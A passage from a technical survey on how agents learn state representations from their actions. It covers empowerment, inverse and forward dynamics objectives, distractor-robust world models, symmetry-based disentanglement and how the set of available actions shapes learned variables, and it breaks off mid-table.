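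In other worlds, φ may recover what ψ misses, as it did for the locked door. However, there are cases where both miss something. Bastankhah and colleagues describe two states, H and K, that the agent reaches equally often whatever it does, so they have the same ψ. Each has three actions:

| Action | From H | From K |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | always J | always J |
| a₂ | always L | always L |
| a₀ | J 20%, L 80% | J 50%, L 50% |

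The action distribution that defines empowerment gives a₁ and a₂ probability 1/2 each and a₀ probability zero, because the outcome of a₀ is a mixture of theirs. Since a₁ and a₂ have the same effects in both states, H and K also have the same φ, and the difference in a₀ is missing from both representations.

For many tasks this loss would be harmless. An agent that wants the results of a₀ from H can get them by choosing a₁ with probability 20% and a₂ with probability 80%. But if a₁ and a₂ use much more energy than a₀, a₀ may be the better choice in only one of the two states, and the agent then needs to know which state it is in.

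### PointMaze, Ant and Kitchen

The larger experiments used METRA, an existing skill-learning method. Its original objective was based on distances between states, but later work showed that it was equivalent to a mutual-information objective. Bastankhah and colleagues added time-correlated Gaussian noise to the observations in three simulated environments. The noise did not affect anything else.

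| Environment | Original observation | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, a point moving through a maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
| Kitchen, a robot seen through a camera | 64 × 64 colour image | 10 × 10 colour patch |

To measure sensitivity, they varied one input at a time and recorded the variance of the representation. In all three environments, the variance was at least roughly a thousand times larger for the original inputs than for the noise. Variance is a squared quantity, so a thousandfold gap means the typical change was about 32 times larger.

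An encoder that ignores noise is useful only if it still retains the agent's position. In PointMaze, linear probes predicted both coordinates from the representation, and their R² quickly approached 1 during training. This is a simple case, with only two numbers to recover and no moving gate. In another PointMaze test, an encoder trained with noise that was independent at each step also ignored noise that was correlated over time or across dimensions.

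The representations also helped with later tasks. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a new agent to maximise the environment's reward using only the encoder's output. In all three environments, this agent earned substantially more than one that received the raw noisy observation. This shows that removing the noise helps, but not that empowerment removes it better than other methods.

A separate PointMaze comparison used bisimulation, which groups states by their rewards and futures. The bisimulation encoder largely ignored noise that was independent at each step, but its sensitivity rose significantly when the noise was correlated over time, because its forward model could predict the noise. The encoder also became much less sensitive to the vertical coordinate when the reward depended only on the horizontal one. METRA's representation did not become more sensitive to correlated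 noise, and the choice of reward cannot make it ignore a coordinate because METRA does not use the reward.

These experiments do not test the distinction between φ and ψ, since METRA uses one encoder for both. They also do not test whether the representation keeps a feature like the gate. The evidence that empowerment removes unstructured noise is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it keeps everything relevant to control.

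### Hidden states and the cost of estimation

Bastankhah and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state, and acknowledge that their theory does not cover hidden information. Hidden information can reduce empowerment to zero. If the agent in the game cannot tell which of two equally likely versions it is playing, pressing A and pressing B each produce a jump half the time, so its empowerment over jumping and crouching is zero. If it can see the version, its empowerment is one bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing more about the current state can raise average empowerment but never lower it.

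An agent that maximises empowerment may not look for hidden information, because other options can give it more empowerment. Csaky (2026), in the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that an agent can maximise empowerment by controlling a distractor and never discover the hidden fact that matters. For example, a robot might have time either to set a panel of eight light switches or to check whether a latch is locked. The switches have 256 possible settings, which give 8 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore set the switches, and its representation would record them but not the latch.

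Estimating empowerment is also difficult. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019) points out that, without assumptions about the distribution, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information requires exponentially many samples. According to the paper, this limits sampling-based methods to low-dimensional spaces.

The discriminator avoids enumerating every sequence, but Levy and colleagues point out that it discourages the agent from changing its skills. The discriminator is trained on the agent's current skills, so if a skill starts to reach somewhere new, the discriminator may not recognise it there. The reward can then be low even though the new set of skills is more diverse. Levy and colleagues therefore give the discriminator the parameters of the policy it is judging, and they report that this lets agents learn significantly more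 skills than existing methods. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) finds a different bias in a version of Gregor and colleagues' method that has no fixed list of skills. In worlds with random outcomes, that version's reward can lead training to a suboptimal set of skills.

These problems affect the representation as well as the behaviour, because the discriminator only has to tell the learned skills apart. If training stops with four skills, one for each corner of the room, an encoder that records only the nearest corner can identify them perfectly. It would still ignore the screen, but also lose the robot's exact position. The theorem about keeping every control-relevant feature assumes that the agent has found the best possible set of skills, which no practical method guarantees.

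## Whether controllable features are enough for a task

An agent that represented everything it could control, and nothing else, would still fail at some tasks. The argument for such a representation makes three claims:

1. An action matters only through what it changes.
2. A factor that no action can change therefore has no bearing on which action is best.
3. An encoder trained on the effects of actions represents everything that the actions can change.

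Factors that an agent cannot change can still affect which action is best, because they can alter what an action does or what its result is worth. This is true even when the reward depends only on the state, in which case an action matters only through what it changes.

The gate changes what an action does. Suppose it switches at random, is open half the time, and wrecks the robot if hit while shut. A robot that sees the gate can wait until it opens. If the representation leaves the gate out, the robot can't tell when it is open and gets through only half the time.

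The screen can change the reward for the same result. Suppose the robot earns 1 for pushing the box left when the screen is green or right when it is red, and the two colours are equally common. The screen is control-irrelevant because it does not affect how the robot or the box moves, but a robot that cannot see it earns only half the available reward on average.

A representation of both controllable and control-relevant factors includes the gate. It still leaves out the screen, as would any representation defined by control, because only the reward connects the screen to the robot's choice.

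### Which objectives keep enough information

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely when a representation is enough for a task. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A representation is sufficient for a set of rewards if any two states that share a representation also have the same Q* for every action, under every reward in the set. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is then guaranteed to find the best policy. If the two states shared only a best action, the representation could still express the best policy, but the agent might be unable to learn it.

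An objective counts as sufficient only if every representation that maximises it is sufficient. Rakelly and colleagues analysed three objectives, assuming unlimited data that reach every state:

- Forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Zₜ, Aₜ), is what the current representation and action reveal about the next representation.
- State-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ ; Zₜ), leaves out the action.
- Inverse information, I(Aₜ ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), is what a later representation reveals about the action, given the current one.

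Forward information is provably sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. When this information is maximized, the representation and the action together predict future states as well as the full state and the action do. Because rewards depend on those states, the representation and the action also predict the return equally well. Two states with the same representation must therefore have the same Q* for each action.

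State-only information is not sufficient. In the counterexample, two states lead to the same pair of next states, but with the actions swapped. If the data come from random actions, merging the two states loses no state-only information, but the agent can then no longer tell which action leads to the reward.

Inverse information is not sufficient either. Rakelly (2022) illustrates this with a car at a traffic light. The car can stop or go, and its reward depends on whether it obeys the light. Whether the car moved fully reveals its action, so representing the light adds no inverse information. But without seeing the light, the car can only guess whether to stop or go. In the formal version of this counterexample, the best policy earns 0.5 on the merged states and 1.0 on the true states.

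Training the encoder to predict the reward as well does not fix this, because the reward at the moment of choosing is the same whether the light is red or green, and differs only after the car has acted.

This result is consistent with the AC-State theorem, which guarantees recovery of the endogenous state. The light is outside that state because it affects neither the car's motion nor anything else the car controls. An encoder that kept the light would also maximise inverse information, so the failure is not inevitable, but the bottleneck that removes a flickering screen would also remove the light.

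Rakelly and colleagues tested this in a video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch a falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from random play, froze them, and trained an agent on each. The agent learned more slowly and reached a lower final score with the bottlenecked inverse encoder than with the forward encoder. A decoder could locate the fruit accurately from the forward representation but not from the inverse one. The gap between the two encoders widened when the researchers added randomly coloured circles to the background.

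The inverse encoder still failed when trained on data from the best policy, even though that policy moves the paddle according to where the fruit is. This is probably because the paddle's movement already reveals the action, so the fruit's position adds no information about it.

The guarantee for forward information can fail when the reward depends on the action itself. For example, a screen might show a new random colour at every step, and the agent might earn a reward of 1 for pressing the button of that colour. The colour does not help to predict the next state, so an encoder can drop it without losing any forward information. This example also contradicts the claim that an action matters only through what it changes.

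Maximising forward information also has a drawback, because the encoder must keep every predictable detail, including the film on the screen. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that a fully general representation needs all of this detail. This is plausible, because a task could depend on any picture the agent can predict. For example, the agent might have to be at the left wall when a particular picture appears.

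### The orientation of a block

The remaining claim is that training on the effects of actions captures everything the agent controls. The sensorimotor world model of Ivashkov and colleagues, which combines a forward and an inverse model, provides a test. In Push-T, the agent must move a T-shaped block to a target position and angle, and it can turn the block only by pushing it.

Ivashkov and colleagues froze the trained encoder and fitted probes to 25,000 of its outputs. They did the same for the encoder trained with SIGReg, which does not use actions. The table shows the probes' R² on held-out images.

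| Quantity | Linear probe: inverse model | Linear probe: SIGReg | Nonlinear probe: inverse model | Nonlinear probe: SIGReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher's position | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Block's position | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Block's orientation | 0.664 | 0.931 | 0.882 | 0.987 |

The inverse model improved how well the encoder represented the pusher but made its representation of the block worse, especially the block's orientation. The nonlinear probe recovered much of what the linear one missed, so part of the problem is how the encoder arranges the information. But the nonlinear probe still left 12% of the variation in orientation unexplained, compared with 1% for SIGReg. This is likely because the pusher's movement is enough to identify the action, so the inverse loss does little to train the encoder to represent the block.

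Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that is irrelevant to the training actions but needed for later tasks. They consider this "a feature rather than a bug". That is a reasonable defence of ignoring the screen, but not of losing information about the block's orientation, which the agent's actions change and the task requires. Too little of that information may have been lost to matter on this task, since the agent planned about equally well with either encoder.

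### Directions in which small errors grow

In other systems, inverse dynamics can preserve controllable features that prediction alone would lose. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study this in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) models predict representations instead of pixels. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small deviation keeps growing unless the agent corrects it, like the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart.

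Consider a system with two state variables, u and v, and an action a:

u′ = 1.2u + a

v′ = 0.5v + a

If the agent does nothing, a deviation of 0.01 in u grows to 0.38 after 20 steps and to 91 after 50, while a deviation in v shrinks toward zero. Suppose the encoder keeps only v. The forward model can predict the next v perfectly from the current v and a, and if v follows a bell curve, the encoder can rescale it to satisfy SIGReg. Both losses are then at their minimum, but the agent cannot see u, so it cannot stop u from growing.

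Toso and colleagues prove that this can happen with every unstable mode of a linear system at once. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, a controller that receives only the representation can stabilise such a system if and only if the representation reveals every mode that does not decay on its own.

A one-step inverse model would not help in the example, because a = v′ − 0.5v, so v alone reveals the action. Toso and colleagues instead predict a whole sequence of H actions from the first and last representations, which they call endpoint inverse dynamics. With two steps, the final values are

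u₂ = 1.44u₀ + 1.2a₀ + a₁

v₂ = 0.25v₀ + 0.5a₀ + a₁

An encoder that keeps only v gives one equation for two unknown actions. Keeping u as well gives a second equation, and the two equations together determine both actions.

The general theorem states that if the inverse model recovers the actions exactly, the encoder preserves every direction that the actions can reach within H steps. Exact recovery is impossible when the action sequence contains more numbers than the representation, so training only reduces the error. A second theorem suggests why training may still favour unstable modes. Over long horizons, the effects of actions lie mostly along these modes. For example, after ten steps, an initial action of 1 has changed u by 5.2 and v by only 0.002.

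The experiments used simulated robots, with encoders that received joint measurements as well as images. On the cart and pole, Toso and colleagues first used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the learned model. It kept the pole up in none of ten trials with the SIGReg model and in all ten with the endpoint inverse dynamics model. A planner that searched over action sequences succeeded in every trial with either model, so the SIGReg encoder had kept enough information to balance the pole. The regulator failed because the SIGReg model was not accurate enough near the balance point.

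The difference was also large for a two-legged walker, even with a search-based planner. The walker covered 9.15 metres on average with endpoint inverse dynamics. With SIGReg, it covered 0.06 metres when the forward model was trained to predict one step ahead and 0.66 metres when it was trained to predict several steps ahead. Planning with the true simulator gave 14.43 metres. In a maze with no unstable modes, SIGReg did about as well as endpoint inverse dynamics.

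These results strengthen the case for multi-step inverse models, at least for things the agent's actions can affect. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the representation will keep information about the gate or the screen, because no sequence of actions affects them.

### Storing the rest separately

Some methods store uncontrollable information in a separate part of the representation instead of relying on the encoder to drop it. An early example is *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022), which sorts information by both control and reward, as CausalDreamer later did. The paper illustrates the four groups with someone who opens a curtain to let in sunlight:

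| | Affects the sunlight | Does not affect the sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | the curtain | a bird that the movement scares away |
| Uncontrollable | the weather | a distant plane |

Only the curtain matters for the decision, because opening it is best whatever the weather. But Wang, Du and colleagues warn that a sailor must not ignore the wind, even though no action changes it. They therefore divide the state into three parts, based on what the agent can safely ignore. The first, x, contains what the agent needs. The second, y, evolves by itself, does not influence x, and can only add a separate amount to the reward. The third, z, can depend on everything but influences neither the reward nor the other parts.

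By these rules, the gate has to be in x because it affects how the robot moves. The screen also has to be in x when the reward depends on its colour and the box's position together. This design handles both cases where controllable features alone are not enough, but it requires knowledge of the reward.

The same world can fit this structure in many ways, including one that puts everything in x. Training therefore minimises

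L = L_recon + α(KLₓ + β KL_y + β KL_z)

where L_recon is the error in reconstructing images and rewards. Each KL term measures how much information a part takes from the images beyond what the model already predicted, and α sets the overall penalty. Because β is at most 1, information usually costs more in x than elsewhere. With β = 0.5, for example, it costs twice as much.

In one test, a robot had to press a button to turn the picture green on a television playing ordinary videos. The model stored the greenness, the button and the robot's arm in x, and the content of the videos, the flickering lights and the camera's shaking in the other part. In this and the other experiments, Wang, Du and colleagues used a simpler version without z, which trained faster and sometimes performed better.

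On three simulated-robot tasks with plain backgrounds, Dreamer scored slightly higher than Denoised MDP, 849 to 801. With video playing behind the robot, Dreamer scored 228 and Denoised MDP 598. When the camera also shook, their scores fell to 99 and 254. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later judged that Denoised MDP separated relevant from irrelevant information, but with high variance and only moderate performance under distraction. Denoised MDP also has to reconstruct the distracting pixels to set them aside.

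Iso-Dream, by Pan, Zhu and colleagues, is another extension of Dreamer. It uses inverse dynamics to separate controllable from uncontrollable changes. One motivating case was driving, where much of what the camera records changes regardless of what the driver does.

*CF-JEPA* needs neither a reward nor a decoder. Its representation has 192 numbers, 128 for the controllable part and 64 for the uncontrollable part. Training combines four losses:

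- A forward loss predicts each part from its own previous value, and only the controllable part's model receives the action.
- An inverse loss predicts the action from the controllable part.
- An adversarial loss trains a network to predict the action from the uncontrollable part, while training the encoder to make that network fail.
- SIGReg spreads out the whole representation to prevent collapse.

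The experiments added coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the image without covering the task. The table shows the share of goals reached on clean images and on images with two rectangles. LeWM has no inverse model.

| Task | LeWM: clean / distracted | Sensorimotor: clean / distracted | CF-JEPA: clean / distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.48 |
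| Push-T | 0.96 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.87 |
| Cube | 0.74 / 0.42 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | 0.87 / 0.33 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.95 |

With two rectangles, the separate parts made a large difference only on Reacher, where the arm is thin and fills little of the image. On the other three tasks, the sensorimotor model, which lacks them, did as well as CF-JEPA. Its disadvantage grew with more rectangles. With 64 on Push-T, it reached 27% of goals, while CF-JEPA reached 57%. On Cube, the two models stayed close even with 128, probably because the robot's own controller moves the gripper to a requested position, so the planner hardly needs the current image.

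On clean images, CF-JEPA trailed LeWM by 0.25 on Reacher and 0.18 on Push-T, although the paper took the other two methods' clean scores from earlier publications. CF-JEPA did better on Push-T with distractors than without them. The paper attributes this to SIGReg, which forces the encoder to fill both parts of the representation even though clean Push-T images contain nothing uncontrollable, so some information about the block ends up in the part that the planner ignores. Probes support this explanation, since they recovered the block's angle and position from the controllable part more accurately after training with distractors. Reserving space for uncontrollable features can therefore leave the planner without some controllable ones.

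CF-JEPA's representation still leaves out the gate, and the paper notes that a person working next to the robot would cause the same problem.

### Judging features over many tasks

Defenders of control-based features reply that a representation should serve many tasks, including ones nobody has chosen yet. In the curtain example, an encoder that kept only what affects the sunlight would be useless for a later task of photographing the bird, while one that kept everything controllable would still represent the bird.

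Bastankhah and colleagues formalize this reply. If a representation captures all the control-relevant features, both controllable and uncontrollable, it is sufficient for any reward that depends only on those features. The agent can then learn each new task of this kind without retraining its encoder, and it does not have to store every predictable detail, as it would with forward information.

This argument is strong when the tasks consist of moving things to chosen places. But the condition on the reward excludes tasks involving the traffic light, the falling fruit or the box that must go left when the screen is green, and a driver faces tasks like these routinely. Averaging over many tasks therefore does not remove the objection, because the result depends on how often the reward involves something outside x.

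The experiments do not show how common such tasks are. In the four tasks used to test CF-JEPA and the sensorimotor model, every goal is an arrangement of things the agent can move, so the agent can ignore everything else without doing worse. Rakelly and colleagues chose their game because its reward depends on something the agent cannot move.

CF-JEPA's design suggests a compromise in which the uncontrollable part could retain the screen's colour, and an agent could learn to use that part when a task turned out to require it. The paper does not test this, since its planner uses only the controllable part.

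## Why different sets of actions pick out different variables

An encoder can keep all the information about what an agent controls and still represent it in many ways. For example, it can represent a point's position on a grid by x and y, by x + y and x − y, or by infinitely many other pairs of numbers. The actions available to an agent partly determine which pair it can identify.

### One grid and four repertoires

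This example uses a large grid without walls and allows only linear coordinates, such as 2x − y. Methods that rely on sparsity, such as ACF, look for a set of coordinates where each action changes only one of them. A move of p cells across and q cells up leaves the coordinate αx + βy unchanged if αp + βq = 0.

| Available moves | Pairs in which every move changes only one coordinate |
|---|---|
| Left, right | y, with x or any x + cy |
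| Left, right, up, down | x and y |
| The four diagonals | x + y and x − y |
| All eight | none |

If the point can move only left and right, the coordinate that stays the same must be a multiple of y. The other could be x or, for example, x + 3y, since "right" adds 1 to both. Within a row, x and x + 3y differ only by a constant, so the moves determine horizontal position in each row but not how the rows line up. ACF can exclude x + 3y if each move has independent random errors in x and y. An inverse model with a bottleneck would drop y, because these moves neither change it nor depend on it.

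When the actions also include up and down, one coordinate must stay the same as the point moves sideways, and the other must stay the same as it moves vertically. Only y and x meet these conditions, apart from changes of scale and starting point.

If the agent can move only diagonally, its actions pick out x + y and x − y instead of the coordinates x and y. Moving up and right adds 2 to x + y without changing x − y, and moving down and right adds 2 to x − y without changing x + y.

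No pair of linear coordinates lets each of the eight moves change only one coordinate. The moves lie along four lines, and each coordinate stays constant along at most one of them. Moves along at least two of the lines therefore change both coordinates.

Choosing the pair of variables with the fewest changes does not help, because six pairs tie. With x and y, the four straight moves change one variable each and the four diagonal moves change two, for a total of 12 changes. The total is also 12 for any other two of x, y, x + y and x − y. The theory of mechanism sparsity does not cover this case, because each diagonal move always changes x and y in the same proportion.

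The selectivity objective is less strict, because each feature needs only one policy that changes it alone. All six pairs reach the maximum score of 2, so this objective does not distinguish between them either. Adding diagonal moves to the straight ones therefore removes the evidence that favored x and y.

The choice of variables also depends on how designers describe the moves. Suppose the eight moves come from a horizontal motor and a vertical one, each of which can run forwards, run backwards or stop. If the learner receives the two motor settings as separate numbers, each number affects only one coordinate, and x and y are again the sparse choice.

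### When the learner knows what the actions do

The extra moves cause trouble because the learner has to work out their effects. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, study the opposite case, where the learner knows exactly how the state changes at each step but not how the state produces the images. They prove that the learner can recover the state up to any invertible transformation that commutes with the known change, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. With several known changes, the transformation must commute with all of them.

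Suppose the learner knows that "right" adds 1 to x on the grid. It could still shuffle the rows and slide each one sideways by a different amount, because moving right would work the same way afterwards. If it also knows that "up" adds 1 to y, it can only shift the whole grid. The diagonal moves are harmless but rule out nothing more, because each combines two known moves.

If the learner knows only a range of possible effects, one effect may look like another. For example, "up" can look like "right" if the learner swaps x and y. This adds to the ambiguity, although Ahuja and colleagues note that allowing more possible effects does not always create more of these confusions.

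### Disentanglement as a property of symmetries

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define disentanglement by how the world can change. Their example is an object that moves around a grid and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. The object can also step through a circle of colours. These changes form a group, which is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, every combination of its members, and the inverse of each.

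Let f turn a world state w into a representation, and let g be a transformation in the group G. The definition has three conditions:

1. Every g has a corresponding effect on representations.
2. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the corresponding effect, so f(g·w) = g·f(w).
3. G splits into independent subgroups G₁ × … × Gₙ, and the representation splits into matching parts, with each part affected only by its own subgroup.

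Each part of the representation can contain several numbers. Higgins and colleagues would accept one part for colour and another for position as a whole, and any rotation of the position axes would then be acceptable.

The definition depends on how someone splits the group, not on which moves are basic. On a 5 × 5 grid with joined edges, there are 25 ways to shift the point, including not shifting it. Both the straight moves and the diagonal moves generate all 25. For example, moving up and right three times and then down and right three times shifts the point six cells to the right, which on this grid is the same as one. The group has six subgroups of five shifts, and any two of them give a valid split, so there are 15 splits. One split corresponds to the variables x and y, and another to x + y and x − y.

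Adding diagonals to the straight moves therefore breaks sparsity but not symmetry-based disentanglement. A diagonal combines a horizontal shift with a vertical one. The drawback is that the definition does not determine which of the 15 splits to use. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that some splits even mix position with colour. They assume that one split is natural, leave finding it to later work, and suggest that agents could discover it by acting. Gravity, for instance, could help to separate vertical movement from horizontal.

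Some groups of actions, such as rotations in three dimensions, do not split into separate parts. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from doing the turns in the opposite order, so rotations about different axes have to share one part of the representation.

### What interaction adds

The definition requires knowing what each transformation does, which still images cannot show. The theorem by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also implies that, for the 5 × 5 grid, there are at least 239 other worlds with the same images and the same group in which the transformations have different effects.

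However, in their own experiment a variational autoencoder recovered x and y, up to scale, from still images alone. The researchers needed transitions only to learn how each move changed those two numbers, which the definition requires. Locatello and colleagues' theorem means that this success is not guaranteed in general, but the experiment shows that the right variables can sometimes be learned without actions.

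Interaction mattered more when Caselles-Dupré and colleagues required every move to have a linear effect. One number per coordinate is too few under this requirement. A linear "right" would multiply the number by some constant c, and five moves return the point to where it started, so c⁵ = 1. The only real solution is c = 1, but then "right" would not move the point at all. Two numbers are enough if they represent the column as a point on a circle, because "right" can then rotate that point by 72 degrees. The full representation needs four numbers, two for each coordinate.

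The still-image model used only two of the four numbers available to it. A version trained on transitions learned all four, but the researchers had fixed in advance which pair each action could change. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) uses similar help. It lists the features each action should leave unchanged and penalises any change to them. *MIRROR* (2026), a method for robot data, fixes linear transformations in advance and learns codes for observations and actions in which those transformations apply. In each case, the designers supply some of the structure that the model might have learned from the actions.

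### Walls and irreversible actions

Many actions have no inverse, so they cannot belong to a group. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) therefore studies whatever structure the actions form. It treats two sequences of actions as the same element if both lead to the same result from every state, and uses a program to work out how the elements combine.

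On a 2 × 2 grid with joined edges, the algebra of actions has only four elements: do nothing, move sideways, move vertically, and do both. Doing both is a diagonal move, so giving the agent diagonal moves would not change the algebra.

Dean and colleagues prove that the elements form a group exactly when every action is possible in every state and has a single inverse that works everywhere. One wall is enough to violate the second condition. If the point is just left of the wall, "right" does nothing, and "left" then moves it away from where it started. The point can still get back from anywhere, but no single action undoes "right" everywhere. With the wall, the algebra has 26 elements.

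This assumes that the agent can choose a blocked move, which then has no effect. If blocked moves are unavailable instead, the same grid's algebra grows to 59 elements. But in a small world with an item that the agent can eat once, making impossible actions unavailable shrinks the algebra from 64 elements to 20. The algebra therefore depends on how the designers treat impossible actions as well as on the world.

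Dean and colleagues extend the symmetry-based definition to these algebras by keeping its conditions but dropping the need for inverses, which allows for irreversible actions such as eating. But even the extended definition does not separate x from y in the grid with the wall, because whether "right" changes x depends on the row. Sparsity is less demanding in this respect, and the pair remains sparse because each move still changes at most one coordinate.

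The extension also gives no method for finding the parts. Dean and colleagues argue that an agent could learn each part separately, but their derivation starts with an encoder that already separates the parts correctly. Their analysis assumes that only the agent's actions change the world, which excludes the room's gate and screen.

A newer approach uses symmetries that hold only in some places. Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón (2026), in *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries*, match two states if every action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same reward and outcome probabilities. The counterpart may be a different action, as with the renamed buttons in the theory of empowerment. Their agent shares what it learns among matching states and learned faster than standard Q-learning in large, dense environments with many partial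 symmetries.

### Causal variables and surgical actions

In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) uses actions to define when a causal model is correct. An action is a map from states to states, produced by running a policy. A simplified model is grounded if acting in the world and then summarising the resulting state gives the same result as summarising the initial state and then applying the action in the model. A similar requirement covers whatever happens after the agent has acted.

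On the open grid, a summary that keeps only x satisfies the condition on actions, because each of the eight moves changes x by the same amount in every row. A summary that keeps only x + y also satisfies it. In the grid with the wall, keeping only x fails, because whether "right" works depends on the row, which the summary omits. Grounding rules out some summaries, but it does not determine which coordinate to use on the open grid.

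Cohen's account of variables comes closer to settling that choice. In one example, a robot arm sets up a row of dominoes, chooses one to push, and waits for them to fall. The variables are the dominoes' final states. If domino B stands directly after domino A, A's final state determines B's, and this remains true if the robot removes an earlier domino. Cohen calls such a rule a mechanism if it also holds under many other actions.

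Placing a barrier between dominoes A and B replaces the rule for B and leaves the rules for the other dominoes unchanged. An intervention that replaces exactly one mechanism in this way is surgical. An action can be surgical for one set of variables but not for another, so Cohen argues that an agent needs to learn skills for intervening as well as the variables.

Treating whole policies as actions reduces the differences between sets of actions. An agent that can only make straight moves can still go right and then up, which adds 2 to x + y and leaves x − y unchanged. Because this policy has the same effect as a diagonal move, the straight moves single out x and y only when each move is considered on its own.

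The model may also include actions that the agent cannot perform. People can ask what would happen to the tides without the moon, even though nobody can remove it. Cohen leaves open which imaginary actions a model should allow. Without a rule for choosing them, we cannot determine which variables belong in the model from the agent's actual abilities alone.

### What the world and the sensors contribute

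When the actions leave several pairs of variables tied, the shape of the world can break the tie. On a 5 × 5 board with edges, all 25 combinations of x and y are possible. The sum x + y and the difference x − y each take nine values, but only 25 of their 81 combinations correspond to a cell. For example, a sum of 3 and a difference of 2 would put the point at x = 2.5. Of the six tied pairs, only x and y allow every combination, so a learner that preferred pairs that allow every combination would choose x and y even with all eight moves.

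This preference can mislead, because variables can be sensible even when many combinations of their values are impossible. Cohen points out that two dominoes cannot occupy the same place, and that the pressure, volume and temperature of a given amount of gas constrain one another.

The agent's body and surroundings matter too. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2021) found this with a simulated robot in an apartment, in *On the Sensory Commutativity of Action Sequences for Embodied Agents*. They had the robot make a random series of movements with one part of its body, then repeat the same movements in a different order from the same starting point. If the final camera images were similar enough, they counted the two orders as equivalent.

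Raising and lowering the torso always gave equivalent images. The wheels did so least often, followed by the arm joints nearest the base, probably because these parts are the most likely to move the robot or its arm into something. A simple version of this effect occurs in the grid, where "left" then "right" takes the point from the leftmost column to column 2, while "right" then "left" returns it to column 1. The same set of actions can therefore have a different structure in a cluttered room than in an empty one. The result also depends on the sensor, since differences that the camera does not show are not counted.

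### The number of states a task needs

The set of actions also affects how many states an agent may have to distinguish. Suppose an agent moves a point on a board and earns a reward when the point reaches the last column. Moving up from the top row makes the point fall off the board, which ends the episode. If the agent can move only left and right, it can ignore the row, but if it can also move up, it has to know whether the point is in the top row.

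Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of state aggregation. It groups histories of observations, actions and rewards if the best achievable return is nearly the same for each possible action. For rewards between 0 and 1, an earlier theorem by Hutter gives an upper bound on the number of groups needed for a policy within ε of the best:

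|S| ≤ (2 / (ε(1 − γ)³))^|A|

Here |A| is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. The exponent comes from each history having one value per action. Dividing the range of each value into K intervals gives K^|A| possible lists of values.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 20,000. Adding the four diagonal moves squares the bound, from 1.6 × 10¹⁷ for four moves to 2.6 × 10³⁴ for eight. This worst-case bound holds for environments of any size, but a fully visible 5 × 5 grid never needs more than 25 states.

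Majeed and Hutter shrink the bound by splitting each action into a series of binary choices. Three choices are enough to select one of eight moves. At each stage the agent compares only two values, so the exponent falls from |A| to 2. Allowing for the extra steps, the new bound is

|S| ≤ 4⌈1 − γ + log₂|A|⌉⁶ / (γ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶)

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For the eight moves, this is about 2 × 10¹². The cost is a longer planning horizon, because each move now takes three decisions. To discount rewards at the same rate per move, the discount factor per decision has to rise from 0.9 to 0.965, so the agent has to look about 29 decisions ahead instead of 10.

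A nearly optimal policy for the binary version is also nearly optimal for the original task. This holds however the moves are assigned to binary codes, so the three choices need not correspond to x, y or any other coordinate.

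## Experiments on how the action space shapes the learned features

In theory, letting a point move diagonally as well as horizontally and vertically can remove the evidence that favours x and y over other coordinates. Very few experiments test such predictions. Researchers who add or remove actions usually measure only the agent's reward, while those who inspect the learned features usually keep the actions fixed. The clearest exception is a small experiment by Ivashkov and colleagues, who used the same moving triangle throughout and varied only which of its movements counted as actions.

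The size of an action space can mean the number of actions, the number of dimensions in a continuous action, or the number of factors the actions can move. The robot in the room has four discrete actions, which can move four factors: its own two coordinates and the box's two. Adding a copy of each button gives the robot eight actions, but it can still move only those four factors. Replacing the buttons with a joystick turns the action into two continuous numbers, and the factors stay the same. Adding a second box raises the number of factors to six without changing the controls.

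### Counting directions in the dot worlds

Ivashkov and colleagues began with a world with one dot on a white 64-by-64-pixel canvas. Each action moves the dot up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically. They trained their sensorimotor world model, which combines a forward and an inverse model, on 250,000 transitions. The encoder outputs 64 numbers.

Principal component analysis was used to find out how many of the 64 numbers the encoder needed. This method finds the direction in which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Two of the 64 directions accounted for nearly all the variation. Evenly spaced dot positions formed a nearly square grid in the representation, slightly distorted at the edges, where the encoder had no training data. The grid was also rotated, but this is little evidence about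 the encoder, because the axes come from the analysis. The analysis shows how many dimensions the representation uses, but not whether any single feature matches x or y.

Four further worlds varied what the agent could control:

| World | Dots | Coordinates in the image | Numbers in the action | Significant directions |
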